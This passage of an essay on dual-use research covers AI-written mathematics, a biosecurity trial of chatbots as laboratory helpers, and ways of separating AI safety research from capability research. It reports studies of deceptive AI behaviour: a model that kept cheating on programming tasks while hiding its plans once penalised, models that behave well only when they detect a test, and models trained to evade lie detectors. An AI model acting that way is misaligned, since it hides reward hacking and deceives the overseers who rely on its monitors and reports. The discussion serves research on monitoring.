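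The study is honest but unfinished by standards internal to inquiry. Readers can't repeat it without the missing details, and a scientist who has only predictions would normally test a few of them. These omissions weaken the study as science, but they were also the responsible choice. Urbina and Ekins refused to go further, even on a computer, because they feared that they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right, and that once they had demonstrated the threat their obligation was "not to push it any further".

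### Mathematics from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it thought significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid services.

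On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the work took six weeks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of 1/2. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

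Some of the October manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Many, but not all, come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

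The evidence for Alpöge's proof is much stronger. He released it as a Lean library of 17 million lines, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics on which Lean proofs build.) They gave four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
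2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that a repeat check with Lean's standard checker was still running on 22 November, but the completed checks had found nothing wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved that day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the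 proof is right.

Alpöge's proof also supports a claim in OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, so if Alpöge's proof is correct, the claim is true even if OpenAI's own argument for it contains a mistake.

Alpöge's aim was about as pure as a researcher's can be. He called the problem "the sacred object in mathematics for me since my childhood", as TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports. But his employer, Anthropic, had made its stock market debut the day before his announcement. He had asked its chief executive whether he could announce the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He said the cynical explanation of the timing was false, and there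 is no particular reason to doubt him. We can't infer from his sincerity what Anthropic hoped to gain by giving him the time and the model.

OpenAI had at least two aims. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it wanted to "enable further progress in mathematics". OpenAI also says that it has posed open problems to its models for more than a year to evaluate them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company expanded these evaluations after its existing mathematics tests became too easy. The manuscripts were therefore partly a by-product of testing. Nobody needed to be curious about all 4,000 problems, though some of OpenAI's staff had long thought about questions that the model answered.

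Most of the theorems have no obvious use. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Some AI-produced mathematics is closer to practical use. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption methods, among the subjects of results from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September.

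People can use the proofs immediately as evidence of what the models can do. Because of the sudden improvement in mathematics, OpenAI thinks a similar burst of discoveries about how to train models is conceivable as soon as 2027. An Axios report, as summarised by Yeni Şafak, mentions both sets of proofs when describing unreleased models that many employees consider too powerful to release safely. Governments can take the proofs as a warning, and competitors can take them as a reason to spend more on similar models. The theorems don't explain how to train such a model, but they reduce competitors' doubt that it is possible, much as the first atomic bombs did for other governments. Classified by its foreseeable end, the mathematics is both pure and applied.

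By internal standards, Alpöge's proof does very well on truth but less well on understanding, which is the aim of pure research. An early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the code and a four-page note because he did not want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty of slop". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation, but for now mathematicians have better grounds for believing the hypothesis than for saying why it is true.

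When OpenAI corrects a manuscript from its release, it keeps the earlier versions public, as good scientific practice requires. But it published hundreds of papers at once and left much of the checking to others. A mathematician quoted in Information Age said that if he had received one of the papers as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants mathematicians to stop working with the company, called the release "a demonstration of power".

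OpenAI also withheld its prompts and the name of the model. This hardly affects the mathematics, since anyone with the skill can check a proof without knowing how it was found. But it makes claims about the model much harder to assess, because without the prompts, outsiders can't repeat the evaluation or tell how much help the model had.

### A trial of chatbots as laboratory helpers

An experiment on the danger itself can be mixed in another way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kinds of laboratory skill needed to build a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of such work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google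 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and were given only safety training and an introduction to language models. The materials were harmless stand-ins, and the researchers designed the tasks so that they did not combine into a method for making anything dangerous.

Four people with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success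 on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chance of success.

The trial had little power to detect an effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution that their figures are not a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep changing.

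The researchers wanted both understanding and use. They wanted to learn whether models that do well on written biology tests can pass on practical skill, which is a question about how people learn, and they wanted to inform biosecurity policy. Pasteur could have studied microbes without caring about beet juice, but it is difficult to measure a danger without producing something people can use to guard against it. Stokes might have called the trial use-inspired basic research if he thought the gap between knowledge and skill was fundamental, and applied research if he didn't.

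The trial's most likely users are AI companies and governments deciding how strict their safeguards should be. An attacker could copy very little from it. Misuse is more likely to come from a company quoting the result for the core tasks as proof that its newer models are safe. Hong and colleagues could foresee this, and their warnings about low statistical power and changing models are a reasonable precaution.

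The trial meets the internal standards best of the three projects. The researchers registered their main outcome before they began, hid the participants' groups from the people who assessed the work, and published their analysis code. They did lower the threshold for success on one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used the models. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the article. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the board. A strict follower of Merton would object to giving a board the power to authorise publication, even though this one approved the article.

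The verdicts on the three projects are as follows, with the mathematics divided between the two companies.

| Project | Researcher's end | Foreseeable end | Standards internal to inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues' reversed drug-discovery program | Applied: a warning about misuse | Applied: better policy, but possible encouragement to poisoners | Honest but incomplete, with details withheld and predictions untested |
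| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Mixed: progress in mathematics and a test of the model | Mixed: few uses for most theorems, immediate use as evidence of capability | Uneven: open to correction, but about half not fully verified at release |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Pure for Alpöge, uncertain for Anthropic | Mixed, for the same reasons as OpenAI's manuscripts | Very strong on correctness, weak so far on explanation |
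| Hong and colleagues' trial | Mixed: measuring a danger in order to guard against it | Applied: mostly protective, with a risk of false reassurance | Strong, despite low statistical power |

The tests conflict most over the drug-discovery program. If Urbina and Ekins had tested their predictions and published everything, the study would have been better by internal standards but much more dangerous. For the Riemann proof, the two tests about ends conflict, because Alpöge's love of the problem doesn't affect what a competitor learns from the solution.

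### Classifying the parts of a project

One way to reduce these conflicts is to classify the parts of a project separately instead of giving the whole project a single label. The question, the method, the artefact (what the work produces, such as a dataset, a program or a proof) and the publication can each have their own classification.

In the drug-discovery study, the question was whether someone could use such software to cause harm, and few people would object to asking it. Urbina and Ekins had doubts about the method, because they had run the program. In his slides, Ekins tells researchers to ask themselves, "Should the work even be done?" The artefact, a list of 40,000 molecules, is the most worrying part. The publication was a warning without the details. A critic who calls the study a public service and another who calls it reckless may not disagree at all if the first means the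 article and the second means the list.

The division also helps with the mathematics. Whether the zeta function's zeros lie on a line is a pure question, and the proof is a pure artefact. The model is a separate artefact with many possible uses, and neither company has released it. So a mathematician can welcome the theorem and still want Anthropic to stop training more powerful models. She can also praise OpenAI for publishing its proofs and criticise it for hiding how it tested the model, without deciding whether the company was "open".

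The danger in the laboratory trial came from the subject of its research question. The method used harmless materials, and the artefacts were mainly records of what people typed, searched for and managed to do. The participants also learned some laboratory skills, but universities teach the same skills to students every year. The complaint that the researchers taught beginners to build a dangerous virus therefore misdescribes the method.

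Classifying the parts separately also helps because people usually decide about them at different times. A funder can support a question but refuse to pay for a particular method. An editor can accept an article and still ask its authors to destroy a list. Calling the whole project pure or applied gives neither of them much guidance.

But the parts of the article depend on one another. Urbina and Ekins could have written that someone might reverse a drug-discovery program without trying it themselves, but readers would probably have paid less attention. The striking fact was that the program produced 40,000 candidates in an evening. Anyone who values the article for the attention it attracted also has to accept some of the method.

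Some individual parts are also mixed. Hong and colleagues asked about a danger, so their question was both theoretical and practical. When OpenAI's staff gave their model a conjecture, they were asking both whether the conjecture was true and whether the model could settle it. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is similarly hard to classify.

The publication of Alpöge's proof can't be divided either. He could not honestly present the proof without crediting Claude, and crediting Claude made public what the model could do. A defender of an intrinsic account will say he was right to publish and to give the credit, while a defender of an ends-based account has to consider what competitors will do with the news. They disagree even though they agree about which part of the project they are judging.

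Other disagreements are about facts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fertig both know that Urbina and Ekins produced only a list, but they differ over how much such a list would help someone make a weapon. A better classification can't resolve this disagreement. The most direct test would be to make the molecules, which nobody should do.

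## Safety research and capability research in AI

Many researchers study the inner workings of neural networks to make AI safer, but engineers have used some of their findings to design faster language models. The same study can therefore look like safety research or capability research, much as Fermi's chain reaction looked pure by one criterion and applied by another. The extremes are easy to classify here too. Testing whether a chatbot will help a poisoner is safety research, and finding a cheaper way to train the chatbot is capability research. For the work in between, people have tried to draw the line by the aim of the research, by what it has to prove and by its measured effect on AI systems.

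### The aim of the research

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. A project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, its purpose is to prevent or lessen the harm done by developing and using AI. The definition covers work on biased hiring software and on models that could help terrorists, whether that work is in engineering, philosophy or law. It excludes ethical work that isn't mainly meant to reduce harm, such as asking whether a government may legitimately let a machine make its decisions, or how AI could improve political representation.

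Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that governs how they apply a word. In AI safety, the concept researchers apply is often narrower than the Safety Conception. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, cites the danger that powerful AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing, and an influential research agenda from 2021 emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". People who think of the field this way treat research on privacy, bias and misinformation as marginal. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards and estimates how likely they are. This approach leaves out philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power, as well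 as proposals to license large models.

The narrower definitions separate related problems. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained, so it would be odd to assign the two faults to different fields. Research on existing systems is also easier to do and to check than research on future ones. Yet if only future catastrophes count, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams. They accept that work on catastrophes should come first if it would prevent the most harm, but they suspect that it wouldn't. Readers can accept the broader definition without sharing that suspicion.

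The Safety Conception explains well which harms count. It is less useful for separating safety research from capability research because it depends on aims, so it has the same weakness as defining pure research by motive. A company may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if it builds the most powerful model before a careless rival does. Training that model would then be aimed at reducing harm, but few people outside the company would call it safety research.

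In his 2023 post *Request*, the safety researcher Nate Soares asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities "directly and purposefully", but exempted those who do so as an unwanted side effect of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He acknowledged that some people who want to do capability research will persuade themselves that it helps alignment. A commenter objected that anyone who read the post would claim the exemption. Some wouldn't, because they think faster progress is good and wouldn't bother with an excuse, but the exemption does favour people who are skilled at describing their own aims.

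### What the research has to prove

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes safety research from capability research by the evidence each needs. He says capability researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that nobody can make it do something hazardous. He also says capability researchers usually report average performance, while safety researchers have to put a limit on the worst outcomes, including rare ones.

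A developer needs only one correct proof to show that a model can prove a difficult theorem, but to show that it never helps poisoners, she has to rule out every way of asking. If testers made 3,000 harmful requests, the model refused them all, and the requests were a random sample of what users will ask, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. That rate still allows nearly 1,000 failures in a million requests. Attackers also search for a weak point and then use it repeatedly, rather than asking at random.

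The two asymmetries are independent. A team might look for hazardous behaviour but report only the average success rate of its attacks, which hides the one attack that always works. Another might train a system for the worst case but publish only its successes.

Navaie compares safety research with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't propose that figure for AI, since nobody has the accident statistics to support it. He argues that evidence should be stricter when the possible harm is graver and harder to reverse. Unlike an aircraft, a model may behave well only because it detects a test. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe.

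These are sensible demands to make of someone who claims that a system is safe, and Navaie bases a code of research practice on them, including a procedure for reviewing dangerous findings. They work less well as criteria for what counts as safety research. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed the remaining risks, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified the papers alone, but it would be strange to conclude that the six without worst-case or adversarial results weren't safety research.

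Some safety research also tries to show that a danger exists. Hong and colleagues' trial of chatbots as laboratory helpers looked for an improvement in beginners' skills, and a tester who tricks a chatbot has shown that the trick works. A company that makes self-driving cars has to limit their worst accidents if it wants to sell any. Its engineers need the kind of evidence Navaie describes, and the product they need it for is also more capable.

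### The measured effect

A third approach is to ignore what researchers want and measure what their work does. They record a safety score and a general capability score before an intervention, then record both again afterwards. Any gain in general capability is a capability externality. In this invented example, two methods make a chatbot refuse more harmful requests:

| | Harmful requests refused | General test score |
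|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 50 |
| After method A | 80% | 50 |
| After method B | 80% | 56 |

Both methods raise refusals by 20 points, but B also raises general capability by 6. Some of B's improvement in safety may have come from its greater capability. If each extra point of capability normally goes with 2 more points of refusals, B's 6 points account for 12 of the 20. Only the remaining 8 are what researchers call differential progress, an improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would have brought. Because A doesn't raise capability, all 20 of its points are differential progress.

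A is clearly better than B. Comparing B with a method C that raises refusals by only 2 points and leaves capability unchanged is harder. One way to compare them is to subtract k points from the safety gain for every point of capability gained, where k is the harm done by each extra point of capability. If k is 1, B scores 20 − 6 = 14 and C scores 2, so B is better. If k is 4, B scores 20 − 24 = −4 and C still scores 2, so C is better. The experiment can't determine k. Someone who expects other companies to reach the same capability next month will choose a low value, and someone who thinks every month of delay is very valuable will choose a high one. People can therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether to avoid capability externalities altogether.

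### How far safety tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a related method to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They wanted to know whether a model does well on safety benchmarks merely because it is more capable. They compared many existing models instead of changing one:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and common sense.
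2. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one reverses the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

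| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
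| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with model capability. A company could therefore improve its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They also blame researchers who relabel their work to attract grants, and readers who assume that anything from a famous safety team must be about safety.

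The results for calibration show how the choice of formula can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the (p − c)² part measures calibration. A weak model that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims to be 60 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90 percent of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that uses only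 the calibration error.

Ren and colleagues argue that people can't classify research areas by reasoning about them in advance. For example, many have thought that resistance to deliberately difficult inputs must be different from general ability, which was roughly true of jailbreaks but false of an older test called ANLI, whose scores had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability. The study also conflicts with classifying research by its aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise models that know more than they do, as safety research. Ren and colleagues found that two datasets used in this research, including QuALITY, mostly measure capability, and concluded that many methods developed with such datasets are repackaged capability research. Both classifications can be right, since researchers may aim to supervise powerful models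 safely but use tests that mostly measure capability.

The correlations are weaker evidence than a before-and-after experiment would be. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford to spend more on safety, so the two scores could rise together even if capability didn't improve safety. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. A patient who asks about a drug is safer with a model that knows the answer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues conclude only that a problem whose tests correlate highly with capability will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, and a test that scored models at random would have a very low one.

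Ren and colleagues list models that are now old, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from the spring of 2024. They recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. They also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including research on transparency, so their figures can't settle the long-running argument about interpretability.

### What induction heads are

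The induction head is one of the best-known discoveries in interpretability research. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, linked it to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given without further training.

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that let each word draw information from earlier words. Suppose the text is "Dr Okafor arrived early, and everyone thanked Dr". Two heads work together to predict the next word:

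1. A head in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it. "Okafor" now carries the information that it followed "Dr".
2. When the model reaches the second "Dr", a head in a later layer looks for a word that followed "Dr" earlier, and finds "Okafor".
3. This later head, the induction head, copies what it found and so makes "Okafor" a more likely next word.

The model can do this with a name that never appeared in its training data, because the rule depends on repetition, not on any particular word. Olsson and colleagues made the broader claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models.

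Later experiments support part of that claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how well three language models continued artificial sequences after all their induction heads were switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, while the model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the models used induction heads for these sequences, though ordinary in-context learning is more varied.

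Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form. Using a modified transformer and a simple task, they proved that training can change the network in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that just three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the input's length. They could have wanted to know this out of curiosity alone, but a developer deciding how to train a model might also want to know it, if the result holds for full-sized models.

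### From induction heads to Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but in 2022 they were still worse than transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the research on induction heads to find out why state space models did worse than transformers at language modeling. In one test, a special symbol appears in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. Small two-layer transformers scored 100 percent, while two existing types of state space model scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a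 particular symbol and the ability to compare symbols across a sequence.

They designed a new layer, called H3, to supply both, and it also scored 100 percent. H3 helped with real text too, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard collection of web pages, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 for one of the older state space models. A hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer, scoring 19.6.

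Several of the same researchers then helped develop Hyena, a more general design that includes H3 as a special case. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch that tries to work out the mechanisms inside a network. Hyena combines information from the whole text by alternating two operations that need little computation. Doubling the length of a text only slightly more than doubles the computation Hyena needs. On texts of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation.

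This is a capability externality, but its size is hard to judge. Interpretability research supplied a test that showed what the older models couldn't do. The engineers still had to invent a layer that could do it, and they drew on other work, including signal processing. Fu and colleagues also used a similar recall test, which they credit to a different source, so they might have found much of the problem without research on induction heads. The tests have lasted, however. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits the recall task to Olsson and colleagues and says it became a popular and fairly cheap way to assess promising new designs.

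The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. A commenter replied that no such advance had reached the best models or held up as models grew. That was a fair reply when H3 and Hyena were new, since the largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters and Hyena's language models had fewer than a billion, but the objection is weaker now. Tri Dao, who worked on both designs, developed the state space model Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023, and they also tested it on an induction task. AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since built large language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Mamba also drew on other work, so interpretability research is only partly responsible for it.

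The same commenter cautioned that because few such advances last, people learn little from each case, and a single success could have a very large effect. That caution still applies, so a short list of past externalities is only mildly reassuring.

### Whether interpretability mainly helps safety

One argument that interpretability mainly helps safety is that it could expose deception. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, watching its behaviour isn't enough, and researchers have to examine its internal workings. Doing so can also prevent false alarms. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was just confused. Developers need to tell the two apart because clearer instructions may fix confusion but not a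 desire to survive.

Defenders of interpretability also argue that it has so far done little to advance capabilities. In the discussion under *Request*, one defender challenged critics to name a substantial advance in the best models that had depended decisively on interpretability, and the best candidate anyone offered was Hyena. Most progress in AI has come from using more computation and data, and clever changes to a network's structure have usually mattered less.

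The argument that interpretability speeds up capability research is that programmers fix a program faster when they can see where it goes wrong. A critic in the same discussion argued that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools of this kind. If so, the poor record so far shows only that the tools don't work very well yet, and they will become useful for alignment and capability at the same time. Another commenter, under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, complained that interpretability had done as little for alignment as for capability, and that researchers had used it in far more papers on capability.

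Measuring effects doesn't settle this dispute as neatly as it settled the invented example. Olsson and colleagues explained existing models, so a before-and-after comparison would show no externality from their research. The whole gain in capability would be attributed to Fu and colleagues, who built something new, even though the first group's discovery helped them. Planck's work on radiation likewise became useful through other people's later research. Measured effects are a good guide to a new training method, whose results appear at once, but a poor guide to research that mainly produces understanding, where people most need one.

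There is little evidence for either side. Interpretability research has probably done little so far to make the best models more capable. That could change quickly if the research succeeds, but its value for safety also depends on that success. Whether researchers should publish their findings is a separate question.

### Training from human feedback

People usually count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research too, and its effect on products has been much easier to see. In its standard form, it has three steps:

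1. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these choices.
3. They train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

The method is useful for safety because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than write one or set out rules for it. They can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by preferring the refusals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include it among the methods for preventing harm.

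People also prefer answers that are clear, correct and helpful, so the same training makes a better product. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose popularity led competitors to spend much more on AI.

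RLHF is therefore mixed work. It had both safety and capability aims, since its developers wanted models that did less harm and were more useful. By Navaie's criterion it is closer to capability research, because a good average rating doesn't measure how bad a model's worst answer could be. Its measured effect on general capability depends on how capability is defined. If it means knowledge of mathematics or medicine, the training may add little, since the model learned most of what it knows beforehand. If it means how much useful work people can get from a model, the gain is very large. Ren and colleagues found that two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations with capability of 78.7 and 62.1 percent. They also found that chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, had an average calibration error 11.5 percent higher than base models, so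 this kind of training may worsen calibration, which is a safety property.

The commercial race that followed ChatGPT resulted from OpenAI's decision to offer it to the public free of charge as well as from RLHF, the training method that critics sometimes blame for the whole race. RLHF made a popular product possible, but a laboratory could have built the same system and kept it for research. Because the decision to release ChatGPT attracted the money, someone can regret that decision and still think the research was worth doing.

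### Using interpretability to train models

Human feedback is based only on what a model says, so some researchers want to use what happens inside it as well. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Its *Intentional Design* compares current training methods to driving a car with a badly connected steering wheel.

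Some safety researchers call the use of interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique" because they fear it would ruin those tools as a way to catch dangerous models. Suppose a detector reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to lie. If developers train the model to avoid the alarm, it may become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The developers would see fewer alarms in either case, so they would have less reason to trust the detector.

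A related experiment makes this fear credible. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering sometimes planned to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing down such plans, it often kept cheating without mentioning them. The researchers monitored the model's written reasoning, not its internal activity, so the result doesn't show that every detector would fail in the same way.

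In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (online by February 2026), Nanda defends the research, though not necessarily its use in the most powerful models. He points out that safety researchers, including himself, have worked on such methods for some time. He doesn't know whether using them to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thinks they could be very helpful and that it would be a mistake not to find out. One possible benefit is that training might remove a model's tendency to deceive while the model is still too unsophisticated to fool the detector, and the model might then never learn to deceive well.

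Participants in the debate also disagree about how soon companies could use these methods. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant said that frontier laboratories would adopt them only for major gains, because doing so would require painful changes to their highly optimised training systems. Another asked why the laboratories couldn't simply add the methods in post-training, when developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The first participant also thought that interpretability might have a profitable use among customers who train their own models. If so, Goodfire's tools will become more valuable whether those customers want an honest model or only one that learns faster.

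Researchers can use small models to test whether training a model against a lie detector makes it more honest or only teaches it to evade the detector. They can train the model against one detector, keep a second out of the training, and then check whether both flag fewer lies. If both do, the researchers have some reason to think that the training made the model more honest. If only the first does, the training has taught the model to evade it. The aim of such an experiment would make it safety research, but if the method worked, a company could use it to train a model towards almost any other behaviour the company could detect.

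## When publishing a dual-use result does more harm than good

Deciding that a finding is safety research doesn't settle whether to publish it, because anyone can read the paper. The readers may include criminals, the officials trying to stop them, and rival laboratories. A researcher has to estimate what each group would do with the result and what it would have known without it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

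In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) separately consider how a result would help attackers, who would use it to cause harm, and defenders, who would use it to protect themselves or others.

Publishing a result helps attackers only if they can use it and would not otherwise have discovered it themselves or heard it from other attackers. Some papers contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless to attackers without expensive equipment and years of practice. Even a purely defensive paper can help attackers, since the design of a detector may show them how to evade it.

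The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the researchers release. A theoretical insight mostly helps people who had nearly reached it themselves, while finished code or a trained model helps people who could never have built it from a description.

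Defenders likewise gain nothing from a warning about a weakness they already knew. A warning about a hidden weakness is valuable if it leads to a defence that works and that people will adopt. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with the key to one door of a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

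Sometimes publishing a result can't help defenders much because there is hardly any defence to find. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published their uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. Since centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities without either becoming much safer.

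The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leaves out accidents, unemployment and the ordinary benefits of science. A result can therefore fail the test and still be worth publishing, for example because it would help doctors more than it would help criminals.

### Why software flaws are a poor model for AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides of the argument that followed borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that attackers would soon build their own models, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy is a poor form of security.

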